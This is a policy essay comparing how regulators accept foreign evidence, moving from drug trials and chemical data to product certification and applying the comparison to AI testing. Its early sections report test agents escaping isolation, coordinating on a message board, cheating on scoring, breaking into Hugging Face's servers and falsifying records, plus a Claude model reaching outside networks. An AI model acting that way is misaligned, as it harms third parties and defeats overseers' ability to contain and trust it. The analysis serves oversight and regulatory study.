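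Like other measures of added risk, capability gain also has a "boiling frog" problem, because each release raises the baseline for the next. California's law doesn't treat rival models as a public source, so a jailbreak that produces the same answer as a rival model could score 1 under the industry proposal and still count in full as a source of risk in California.

For the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. The proposal does not set a score at which a government should intervene, and the developer would presumably do the first scoring itself.

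### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that these models ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public models because the test was meant to measure what they could do. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved.

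The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some agents with apparently impossible tasks found ways around both limits. They set up a message board, shared what they learned and looked for ways to cheat. On July 11, agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, using login credentials exposed online and previously unknown software flaws. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to the agents, and the company announced its involvement two days later.

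Much of the public evidence comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. Many had already worked out the right answers by cheating but expected the scoring program to check their method. OpenAI's version didn't check it, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

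As a result, the benchmark score is weak evidence of hacking ability. An agent that gives the right answer to an impossible task has cheated, and a regulator who counted that answer as a successful hack would be mistaken. The break-in is much stronger evidence than any benchmark score, because the servers were real and the vulnerabilities were new. It is also evidence of behaviour the test was never designed to measure, since some agents recognised that the break-in was outside the scope of their task and joined in anyway.

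METR's investigation was unusually open for this field, with more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but it had limits that matter to anyone who wants to use it as legal evidence. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates in scope and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. It says it stands by its conclusions but knew, when making judgement calls about the drafting, that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again.

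The investigation can therefore help establish what the agents did in mid-July, but not what OpenAI should have expected, because it didn't cover their activity in May and most of June. According to OpenAI's own account, which fills part of that gap, an internal team had noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 didn't understand what it meant. Testing then resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

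### What the American authorities asked

California sued OpenAI on November 16. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes claims under two laws much older than SB 53, the state's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, which deals with conduct that endangers the community. The suit alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from, and that the company's public promises about safety were deceptive. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly and that California was singling it out for a problem every major lab has found.

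Under SB 53, California's easiest route would be the clause on deception. METR found that agents had looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. The exception for staged deception should not apply to a hacking test, but California would still have to show materially increased catastrophic risk. The older laws don't require that, and they let the state seek broader remedies. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the attorney general wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

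According to the suit, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret without a definition of "lost control" or the total number of runs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments alone, so 80 events could be a tiny share of the total. The share may not matter much for a nuisance claim, because a single escape can harm outsiders.

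The state is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, so the amount OpenAI could owe depends on how the court counts violations. The total would be $200,000 if each of 80 events counted as one violation, and $2.5 billion if each of a million misled customers did.

Other states described the event differently. Fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in early August and told it to preserve its records, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). In the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the coalition describes OpenAI as "releasing" an experimental model, whereas OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal one under test. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena over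 a "massive" data breach. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

The Federal Trade Commission is concerned with consumers. On October 14, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic each a demand of more than 50 pages for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Axios reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The request for marketing material suggests the agency wants to compare what the companies promised with what they knew. If OpenAI had made no promises about its safeguards, the break-in would have been just as serious for Hugging Face but much less useful for a consumer protection case.

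### Does the EU's research exemption apply?

The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about similar events. During Anthropic's tests, a Claude model reached the internet and gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests in October. Constantin reports that these cover security, outside evaluation, the monitoring of how models are used, and whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Commission also wants to know whether the agents hit any organisations based in the EU. Its decision on formal investigations could slip to January, according to a report cited by Stanciuc.

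The Commission has to show that the AI Act applies before it can find that either company broke it. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover either incident, because both happened during tests. Their argument is strongest for OpenAI's research model, which did most of the damage and was never meant for release.

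The Commission could, for example, cite Article 55 in response. It requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. But the exclusion in Article 2 applies to the whole Act, including Article 55, so the Commission would have to argue that OpenAI already had these duties because of its other models, and that the duties included safe development.

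The Act also says that the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which it defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, in order to collect data. Hugging Face's servers were real, but OpenAI didn't intend to test anything on them, so the argument that this was real-world testing looks weak.

A narrower argument relies on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents played a smaller part in the attack but reproduced one of the exploits and copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset. The exclusion covers only testing before a model goes on the market, so it would be hard to apply to OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol if the company had already placed that model on the EU market by July.

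Like the American states' exception for staged deception, the exemption in Article 2 keeps the law from discouraging tests. But it makes most sense for tests that affect nobody outside the laboratory. One workable reading would protect what developers find in a test but not a failure to contain the test. It would exempt 3 bad trials out of 50 with an unreleased model, but not an attack on another company. It is uncertain whether the text of Article 2 allows this distinction, and no court has ruled on it.

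OpenAI could also object to a fine for what happened in July, because the Commission's power to fine developers began only on August 2, about three weeks after the attack. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that poor containment continued into August.

| Authority or rule | What the break-in counted as | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | An unfair and deceptive business practice and a public nuisance | Alleged in court, no ruling |
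| California's SB 53 | Possibly a critical safety incident, through the clause on deception | Inferred |
| Federal Trade Commission | A possible violation of consumer protection law | Under investigation |
| EU AI Act | A possible failure to assess and reduce systemic risk, unless the research exemption applies | Questions sent, no finding |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, to report within five days if the Code covers the test | Inferred |
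| China's generative AI rules | Nothing, because the research model was not a service open to the public in China | Inferred |

By early December, no authority had ordered OpenAI to do anything about its models in response to the attack. OpenAI took the strongest measures, locking away the research model's weights and delaying some of its training. The Commerce Department, by contrast, had acted against Fable 5 within three days of its release, over a finding with no reported victim, because export law let it restrict a product based on risk alone. California has to prove in court that OpenAI broke a rule, and the Commission has to establish a breach before it can impose a fine.

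## How medicine and chemical safety accept foreign test data

When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, it released no test data that a British or European authority could have used to make its own decision. Drug and chemical regulators handle foreign evidence better. A company can support an American drug application with a trial from Poland or Japan, even though American officials had no part in it. Those officials assess the results themselves rather than rely on a foreign regulator's conclusions.

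Under data acceptance, an authority uses test data produced abroad but makes its own decision. This usually requires shared rules for running tests, a way to inspect whoever ran them, and a check that the results hold under local conditions. It requires less trust than mutual recognition, in which authorities also treat each other's inspections, certificates or decisions as valid.

### The US rule on foreign clinical trials

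A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first file an "investigational new drug" application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Trials abroad don't need one, but a regulation, 21 CFR 312.120, sets the conditions under which the agency will accept a trial run without one as support for an American application. FDA's *Human Subject Protection* (2008) explains the current version of the regulation.

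Suppose a company has tested a blood pressure drug on 2,000 patients in Poland. To count in the United States, the trial must meet these conditions:

- It was well designed and well conducted.
- It followed good clinical practice, a standard for running, recording and reporting trials that makes the data credible and protects the participants.
- An independent ethics committee approved it in advance and kept reviewing it, and the participants gave informed consent, with a narrow exception for life-threatening situations.
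- The FDA can check the data through an inspection on site if it considers one necessary.

The company has to document all this by submitting eleven items listed in the regulation, including the investigators' qualifications, a detailed summary of the protocol and results, the ethics committee's decision, any incentives offered to participants, and how the company monitored the trial. The FDA can also ask for individual case records. A company that can't meet a requirement can request a waiver, for example by proposing another way to achieve the same purpose.

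During the consultation on the rule, some companies and other commenters asked for easier ways to comply. One wanted the FDA to waive the requirements for any European trial with a number in the EU's trial database, and for Japanese trials run under Japan's own standard. The FDA refused because it wanted evidence about each trial. It considers the findings of foreign inspectors but keeps the right to send its own inspectors, though its guidance on the rule, FDA (2012), acknowledges that a lack of resources limits how many foreign sites it can inspect.

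A trial that fails these conditions can still count against the drug. The company must submit it, and the FDA examines it for safety problems. Otherwise, a company could hide harmful results by running a trial that didn't meet the conditions. If the Polish investigators had not obtained proper consent and 12 patients had suffered liver failure, the FDA could not use the trial to support approval, but it could still treat the liver failures as a reason to reject the drug.

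An application that relies on foreign data alone must meet stricter conditions. A separate section of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Foreign data* (2006), also requires that the data apply to the American population and American medical practice, and that the investigators be of "recognized competence".

Companies can meet the good clinical practice standard by following E6, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry. The FDA accepts trials that comply with E6 but left it out of the regulation because other countries use comparable standards and the agency didn't want its rules to depend on a document that others could change. It had just removed a reference to the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code, partly for that reason.

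This flexibility has been useful because E6 changes. The main parts of its latest revision, E6(R3), took effect in the EU in July 2025, and another annex follows on January 15, 2027 (European Medicines Agency, *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*). The FDA published the revision in September 2025 as guidance that isn't legally binding (Bieze, 2025, *FDA Publishes ICH E6(R3)*).

The EU Code's appendix on evaluations and the draft American practices for benchmark tests are early versions of a standard for conducting AI tests, but authorities in different countries have not agreed to accept any such standard. The European Commission can run its own evaluations of a model, but an authority that receives a foreign institute's result generally has no right to inspect the test logs or question the testers.

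### Bridging studies

A sound trial in one country may not reliably predict a drug's effects in another. Under EMA's *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998), the European edition of ICH guideline E5, the regulator first asks whether the data meet its own requirements, such as those for the comparison treatment and the outcome measured. If they do, it asks whether the results would hold for its own population.

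The guideline's term "ethnic factors" covers much more than ancestry. It includes intrinsic factors, such as genes, age and body weight, and extrinsic factors, such as diet, smoking, medical practice and the way local doctors run trials.

Drugs differ in how sensitive they are to these factors. Results are less likely to carry over if the body breaks a drug down through a single enzyme that varies genetically, or if a small change in dose greatly changes the effect, and more likely to carry over if patients tolerate a wide range of doses. If the drug is insensitive to these factors and the two regions have similar medical practice, the company may not need a local study.

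Otherwise, the regulator can ask for a bridging study, a small extra study showing that foreign data hold under local conditions. Suppose the Polish trial found that 20 mg of the drug lowers blood pressure by 12 points, and the company wants to sell the drug in Japan. A bridging study with 200 Japanese patients could have several outcomes:

- If 20 mg lowers blood pressure by about 12 points with similar side effects, the Polish data carry over.
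- If 10 mg is enough to produce the same fall with similar side effects, the Polish data can often still carry over, with a lower dose for Japan.
- If the drug doesn't work, the company needs new full-size trials.

In the first two cases, 200 patients allow the regulator to use evidence from 2,000. However, the smaller study may provide little evidence about rare side effects. The guideline estimates that it takes about 300 patients to assess serious side effects that occur in about 1% of patients. By the same arithmetic, it takes 299 trials without a failure to show that an AI model's failure rate is below 1%.

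FDA officials have become less enthusiastic about bridging studies. In slides that accompany Singh's *FDA Opening Remarks* (2022), Paz Vellanki, a clinical reviewer at the agency, objects that the studies are often small and not randomised, and measure less meaningful outcomes than the original trial. Running trials in one region after another also delayed patients' access to important drugs.

### One trial for several regulators

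The alternative is to run one trial in several regions at once. ICH guideline E17, published in Europe as EMA's *General principles for planning and design of multi-regional clinical trials E17* (2017), describes how to do this under a single protocol. It encourages the company to consult the regulators while planning the trial, because all of them have to accept its main outcome. If the regulators have good scientific reasons to disagree, the protocol can include a separate main outcome for each.

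Regulators may also disagree on how precise the answer must be. In a non-inferiority trial, a company tries to show that its drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. Suppose both drugs work in 80% of patients, one regulator accepts a margin of 10 percentage points, and another accepts only 5. With common statistical settings, the first margin requires about 340 patients in each group and the second about 1,350, because halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. If the regulators can't agree, the guideline recommends planning for the stricter margin.

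The company must then divide the patients among regions. Suppose 80% of people with a disease live in one region, 15% in another and 5% in a third. A trial of 600 patients in these proportions would include only 30 from the smallest region, too few to show much about that region. Recruiting 200 patients from each region would make comparisons easier but could take much longer. The guideline recommends a balance between the two. It advises against requiring a convincing result in every region separately, because that could make the trial too large to run.

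After the trial, researchers check whether the drug worked similarly in every region. Results can differ between regions even if their populations respond to the drug in the same way. For example, if the drug helps severely ill patients most, it will appear to work better in a region where hospitals enrolled more of them. Researchers can detect this only if they recorded severity the same way everywhere, so the guideline also calls for standard training and, preferably, central assessment of laboratory results and scans.

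The joint exercises of the international network of institutes are the closest AI testing has come to such trials, but they were meant to improve methods, and no regulator had agreed beforehand to base a decision on the results. AI testing also has no agreed criteria, like those in E5, for when a foreign result needs a local check.

### Why a Chinese cancer trial was not enough

In 2022, the FDA had to decide whether one trial from China could support American approval of sintilimab, an antibody that helps the immune system attack tumours. Innovent Biologics, a Chinese company, and its American partner Eli Lilly wanted to sell the drug for a common type of advanced lung cancer.

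The trial, ORIENT-11, randomly assigned 397 patients in China to chemotherapy with either sintilimab or a placebo. Half the patients on sintilimab went at least 8.9 months before their cancer grew or they died, compared with 5.0 months in the placebo group. At any given time, the sintilimab group's risk of either event was about half the placebo group's. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a difference this large.

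The FDA's main objection was to the trial's choice of comparison treatment. Three days before the first patient joined ORIENT-11, the agency had given full approval to pembrolizumab, a similar antibody, in combination with chemotherapy. In the trial behind that approval, the combination had roughly halved patients' risk of death compared with chemotherapy alone. ORIENT-11 showed that sintilimab with chemotherapy was better than chemotherapy alone, but American doctors needed to know whether it was at least as good as pembrolizumab with chemotherapy.

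The outcome measure was also a problem, because approvals of similar drugs for this stage of lung cancer had generally relied on longer survival, and ORIENT-11 did not formally test survival. By the final analysis, 47% of the placebo group had switched to sintilimab, which makes a survival benefit harder to detect. Vellanki points out, however, that trials of similar drugs had found a benefit despite such switching.

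The FDA also doubted that the patients were similar enough to Americans with this cancer:

| | ORIENT-11 | US patients |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 61 | About 70 |
| Male | 76% | About 50% |
| Current or former smokers | 65% | About 85% |
| Asian | 100% | About 6% |

69% of the trial's patients had also taken herbal medicines, with unknown effects. The companies' modelling suggested that the body handles sintilimab similarly in Chinese and White patients, but their American data came from only 39 people, none of whom had lung cancer.

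The FDA also questioned the data. China approved the pembrolizumab combination in March 2019, while ORIENT-11 was under way, but the investigators did not mention the approval in the consent form, even when they issued a new version that August. FDA inspectors had visited only a few of the sites.

On February 10, 2022, the agency put the case to its outside cancer advisers, who voted 14 to 1 that the companies should have to run another trial to show that the results applied to American patients and medical care. According to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2022), the committee was persuaded by the evidence on efficacy and safety but not convinced that it applied in the United States. The dissenting member thought multi-regional trials were ideal but should not be a fixed condition for approval.

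The companies offered to run a further study of 150 patients in the United States, Europe and China. It would have compared how often tumours shrank at two doses of sintilimab, but it still wouldn't have tested the drug against an approved antibody. In March 2022, the FDA declined to approve sintilimab. The companies said the agency had recommended a multi-regional trial against the standard treatment, with survival as the outcome.

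The objection about the comparison seems the strongest, because it would apply equally to a trial with the same design run in Ohio. ORIENT-11 did not meet the regulator's own requirements, which are the subject of the first question in guideline E5. A bridging study is meant to address the second question.

The objection about the population is weaker. According to the minutes, committee members didn't expect the drug to work very differently in Americans. The pembrolizumab trial wasn't very representative either, since 94% of its patients were White and 2.3% were Black, compared with about 79% and 15% of American patients with this cancer.

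The FDA can be more flexible when a disease is rare, a drug is a new type or patients have no good alternative. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Nixes Approvals Based Only on Foreign Data* notes that regulators have accepted foreign data for highly novel therapies. The same Chinese trial might have been enough if American patients had not already had access to a similar antibody.

AI evaluations could fail in the same way, because a regulator can't use a test that compares a model with internet search to judge how much risk the model adds beyond existing chatbots. Local conditions are less of a problem for AI testing, since the same model version can run in both countries. A hacking score should carry over more easily than a cancer result, but a refusal rate may not, because safeguards can be weaker in other languages.

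### The same trials, opposite decisions

Two regulators can accept the same data and still disagree about the product. For example, the American and European applications for Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab both relied mainly on two large international trials with nearly identical designs. Biogen had stopped both trials early because the drug seemed unlikely to work. In a later analysis, one trial showed that patients on the high dose declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, while the other showed no benefit. In both trials, the drug clearly reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's.

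The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021, although none of its outside advisers had voted to accept the favourable trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. It used accelerated approval, which can be based on a substitute measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The agency decided that the fall in amyloid met this standard and required Biogen to run another trial to confirm the benefit.

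In December 2021, the European Medicines Agency's committee recommended refusing to authorise the drug. It agreed that the drug reduced amyloid but found no established link between that effect and any improvement in patients, and it considered the two main trials' results contradictory. It was also concerned about swelling and bleeding in the brain, which scans had shown in about 41% of patients on the high dose and 10% of those on placebo, though most had no symptoms.

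The regulators disagreed mainly about how much weight to give a fall in amyloid. The EU has an early approval procedure too, but the committee must still find that the benefits outweigh the risks. Biogen withdrew its European application in 2022 and gave up the drug in 2024. Neither authority had to repeat the trials to reach its own decision. AI regulators already decide separately, but they rarely have the same full test data.

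### Chemical tests that governments must accept

The FDA judges each foreign trial individually, but for chemicals, governments have promised in advance to accept each other's data. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, set up the Mutual Acceptance of Data system in 1981. Under this system, a government must accept a safety test from another participating country if the laboratory followed an OECD test guideline and the OECD's principles of good laboratory practice. Some countries outside the OECD, including India and Brazil, have joined the system.

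A test guideline specifies how to carry out one type of test. The guideline for the Ames test, for example, describes how to test whether a chemical causes mutations. Laboratory staff take bacteria that can't make an essential nutrient, expose them to the chemical, and count how many colonies regain the ability through mutation. The guideline calls for at least five bacterial strains and five concentrations, with and without enzymes that imitate the liver's effect on the chemical. Two laboratories that follow it should therefore get comparable results.

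Good laboratory practice covers how the work is organised. A single study director is responsible for the whole study and approves a written plan before it begins. Quality assurance staff check the study but take no part in conducting it. The laboratory archives the raw data so that inspectors can reconstruct what happened.

These rules grew out of a scandal in the 1970s. American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large testing company, had faked many of its safety studies, which even a perfect test method cannot prevent.

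Each government inspects the laboratories in its own country and audits some of their studies. Other participating governments normally rely on those inspections, but can ask for an audit of a particular study. Teams from other countries also periodically evaluate each national inspection programme. This requires more trust than the FDA's rule on clinical trials, because the country receiving the data doesn't usually send its own inspectors.

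In return, companies avoid repeating many tests. Suppose a test costs €100,000 and uses 50 animals. If ten countries each required their own, the company would spend €1 million and use 500 animals to answer the same question. The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that the organisation's work on chemicals saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year. An earlier estimate, based on data from 2006 to 2008, was about €177 million after costs. Both estimates come from the OECD itself and cover its whole chemicals programme, of which the data system is a major part.

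The system obliges governments to accept foreign test data but lets them draw their own conclusions from it. A government can't demand a second Ames test just because the first was done abroad. It can still require other kinds of test, interpret the result differently, or ban a chemical that another country allows.

Such decisions can differ widely, as they do for the weedkiller atrazine. The EU limits any single pesticide in groundwater to 0.1 micrograms per litre, however toxic it is, and refused to approve atrazine in 2004 because the evidence didn't show that concentrations would stay below that level. The United States still allows atrazine, with a limit of 3 micrograms per litre in drinking water. Even if both governments fully trusted the laboratory, a reading of 1 microgram per litre would be ten times the European limit but a third of the American one.

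AI testing has no equivalent of the OECD's binding promise to accept data or its network of national inspectors. The international network of AI institutes has agreed on principles that include some of the same practices as good laboratory practice, such as explaining methods and checking records, but nobody inspects laboratories for compliance with those principles. Stable test guidelines may be the hardest part to copy. Laboratories still use the Ames test more than forty years after the OECD adopted a guideline for it, while AI models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose in about six months from under 1% to nearly 100% with a provider adapter.

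## How product certification crosses borders, and where it fails

The OECD's chemicals system covers only test data. To sell a kettle or a radio abroad, a manufacturer often also needs someone to certify that the product meets the importing country's rules. Article 6.1 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires governments to accept the results of each other's tests, inspections and certifications "whenever possible", even if the procedures differ from their own.

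A government has to accept a foreign result only if it is satisfied that the foreign procedure gives as much assurance as its own. It can ask whether the foreign laboratory is competent and likely to remain so, and it must treat accreditation under international standards as a sign of competence. It can also choose to accept only results from bodies that the exporting country has designated. The treaty covers industrial and agricultural products, so it may not apply to an AI model that foreign customers use only over the internet.

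The same article encourages governments to negotiate mutual recognition agreements, which settle in advance whose results count. These agreements differ in what they ask authorities to trust. If a German laboratory tests a kettle for the American market, American authorities could recognise:

- the laboratory's competence, and therefore its measurements;
- a German inspection of the factory;
- a German certificate that the kettle meets American rules;
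- Germany's decision to allow the kettle on sale under its own rules.

The last option requires the most trust and is very rare. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, found only two examples, one inside the EU and one between Australia and New Zealand. Shops in New Zealand can generally sell anything that is legal to sell in Australia, and vice versa, with exemptions for some goods, including gaming machines and certain risky foods.

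### The US–EU agreement of 1998

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States* (1998) mostly used the third option. Certifiers on each side could check a product, such as a radio, against the other side's rules. Neither side had to accept the other's standards or change its level of protection.

Each side designated its own certifiers and laboratories and had to audit them regularly. The other side had 60 days to accept a proposed certifier or laboratory or contest it with documented evidence. If one side later doubted an accepted one, the two sides discussed it in joint committees. If the committees couldn't agree within about 20 days, the doubting side could have it suspended, though its earlier certificates normally stayed valid. Regulators could still take a dangerous product off the market immediately, but had to explain why within 15 days.

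The agreement covered six sectors, with very different outcomes:

| Sector | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | In operation from December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other) | In operation from December 2000 |
| Recreational boats | In operation from June 2000 to 2006 |
| Electrical safety | Never in operation |
| Medical devices | Never in operation |
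| Drug factory inspections | In operation only from November 2017 |

Telecommunications was relatively easy because the industry increasingly relied on international standards. But the EU had also begun to let manufacturers declare their own equipment compliant, so American exporters had less need of a certifier. American boatbuilders made little use of the boat annex because they preferred the European certifiers they already worked with. The annex stopped operating after the EU added rules on noise and emissions, which the annex didn't cover.

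The electrical safety part of the agreement failed because the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) didn't trust the European checks. OSHA requires independent laboratories to approve most electrical equipment used at work. Under the agreement, it had to rely on European authorities to visit and assess laboratories in their own countries. OSHA received applications from 15 countries, largely in languages other than English, and rejected several as incomplete. It also insisted on making its own visits and began charging for the process. Correia de Brito and colleagues think a working joint committee could have solved the language and paperwork problems.

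In January 2003, the EU suspended its obligations on electrical safety. The *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003) attributes the suspension to the United States' failure to follow the agreed procedures for recognising European laboratories.

OSHA explained its caution later, when the European Commission asked it to accept manufacturers' own declarations of conformity for some electrical products. OSHA's *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010) rejected the request because American law requires a high degree of protection for workers, and OSHA had no valid statistics showing that self-declaration provided it. OSHA also estimated that such a system would cost it $360 million a year, compared with about $1 million for its existing programme. It lets its approved laboratories use test reports from an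 international scheme, but it doesn't accept certificates from foreign certifiers directly.

The dispute also threatened the sectors that worked, because under the original terms, telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility could start only after a representative number of laboratories had won acceptance for electrical safety. USTR's *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions* shows that the two sides later amended the transition terms for both sectors.

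The US and EU had three years to build confidence in each other's medical device certifiers. By the end, neither was ready to list any, according to FDA's *The US/EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2002). They extended the deadline by two years, but the medical device annex never came into operation. Correia de Brito and colleagues estimate that the sectors where the agreement worked covered only about a fifth of the trade that negotiators had hoped to help.

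### Why drug inspections took until 2017

Drug regulators inspect factories to check that they make medicines cleanly and consistently. The 1998 agreement gave the FDA and its European counterparts three years to decide whether their inspection systems were equivalent. The FDA thought this meant reviewing each member state's laws and practices as well as EU law, and the two sides never finished the work.

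In 2012, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to recognise foreign inspections (FDA Law Blog, *Brave New World*, 2017). The same law made it easier for the agency to share inspection reports containing trade secrets. From 2014, FDA staff observed the EU's internal audits of national inspectorates, then assessed each inspectorate separately. *Remarks of Dara Corrigan* (2017), a speech by the FDA official then in charge of global operations, mentions that the inspectorates differed in their funding and conflict-of-interest rules.

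The FDA assessed whether each EU inspectorate was "capable", which didn't require procedures identical to its own. FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023) lists the criteria, including legal powers, trained inspectors, adequate resources and control of conflicts of interest. The audits used 78 indicators from an international inspection scheme. The FDA recognised the first eight inspectorates, including those of France, Italy and the UK, on November 1, 2017 (BioPharm International, 2017). It had assessed all the EU's human-medicine inspectorates by July 2019.

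The FDA had a strong practical reason to make this work. Between 2011 and 2015, it did 43% of its foreign inspections in the EU, where only about 5% found problems serious enough to call for regulatory action. In 2016, the figure was 14% in India and 22% in China. If the FDA moved 100 inspections from the EU to China and the extra factories were like those it already inspected, it would find about 17 more serious problems. The gain could be smaller, because the FDA may already inspect the riskiest Chinese factories first.

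Recognition doesn't bind the FDA to a European conclusion. The FDA can still inspect any factory itself, and each side decides how to act on the facts in a report. A European finding of non-compliance can end sales in the EU, while the FDA might respond to the same facts with a warning letter, which is only advisory.

### Common Criteria: recognising the results of attacks

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. Testing under the standard is closer to AI safety testing than kettle testing is, because evaluators deliberately attack the product. About thirty countries recognise Common Criteria certificates, but only some of them issue them.

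The developer first writes a "security target", which sets out what the product protects, against which threats and under what conditions. A licensed laboratory, usually paid by the developer, tests these claims, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work. The developer also chooses an assurance level from 1 to 7. At level 1, evaluators mainly check that the product works as described and search for known weaknesses. At level 4, they also examine the detailed design and some of the source code. Level 7 requires a formal mathematical description of the design. A higher level means closer scrutiny, but a product with modest security claims can still reach a high level.

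The level also determines how strong an attacker the product has to resist. Evaluators score each successful attack by the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. An attack that takes an expert (6 points) up to a month (4 points), with easy access (1 point), public information and ordinary equipment (0 points each), scores 11. A product with this weakness can pass at level 2, where it has to resist attacks that score up to 9, but fails at level 4, where it has to resist attacks that score up to 13. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks also rates how much effort an attack takes, but it has no pass mark.

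Until 2014, members of the arrangement recognised certificates up to level 4. Since a revision that year, they have generally recognised only the parts of an evaluation up to level 2. They recognise parts up to level 4 only when the evaluation follows a "collaborative protection profile", a set of requirements and tests that governments, laboratories and companies have written together for one type of product. Deeper testing depends heavily on the evaluator's judgement, so two good laboratories can reach different results. The members therefore limited recognition of it to products for which they had agreed on the method.

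A smaller group of European countries also recognised higher levels for smart cards and similar devices. Their laboratories and manufacturers had worked closely together for years and kept shared lists of attack methods, so the countries had better reason to trust deep testing.

Before a country's certificates gain recognition, experts from other members observe its certification body at work, and they repeat the check periodically. A government can still refuse to recognise a certificate if doing so would conflict with its law, and in particular if it wants to use the product to protect classified information. This exception covers some of the most sensitive uses, where a weak foreign test could do the most harm and a government may not want to reveal which attacks it fears.

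Certificates can also be narrower than buyers assume. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in October 2002, and the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in it the following August. The certificate covered a particular configuration and assumed that users were well managed and not hostile, which wasn't true of the internet. A similar problem arises if a regulator reads "passed red-teaming" without knowing which attackers the testers imitated.

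High certification levels don't rule out serious mistakes either. In 2017, researchers announced a flaw in how certain Infineon chips generated encryption keys. The chips had been certified at a high level, and Estonia, which had used them in its national identity cards, had to suspend the digital certificates of about 760,000 cards. Countries that relied on the original evaluation were also exposed to any flaws it had missed.

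### One test or audit for several authorities

Authorities can share evidence about a product without approving it jointly. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) set up an arrangement in 2000 to help laboratories' results gain acceptance abroad. A national accreditation body assesses, usually against the standard ISO/IEC 17025, whether a laboratory can carry out particular tests competently. Accreditation bodies from other countries evaluate the national body and return periodically. If it no longer meets the requirements, they can suspend it from the arrangement. Under this arrangement, countries that set different limits for a substance such as atrazine can rely on the same laboratory's measurement.

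But accreditation doesn't oblige a regulator to accept the result. When companies suggested that OSHA rely on laboratories accredited under ILAC's arrangement, OSHA replied that it would first have to determine that those laboratories tested products as effectively as the ones it had approved itself. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission relies more on the arrangement. It requires laboratories that test children's products to be accredited by an ILAC member, but it also keeps its own list of laboratories it accepts.

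The Medical Device Single Audit Program does something similar for factories. Regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States began a pilot in 2014 and moved to full operation in 2017. One auditor checks a manufacturer's quality management against an international standard and the extra requirements of each country where it sells its devices. The manufacturer has one audit instead of several, and every regulator can read the same report.

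The regulators then use the report in different ways. Since 2019, Canada has required a certificate from the programme for all but the lowest-risk devices. The FDA accepts the audits in place of its routine inspections but still sends its own inspectors when it suspects a specific problem. The programme assesses how a company works, so each regulator decides separately whether to allow a particular device on its market.

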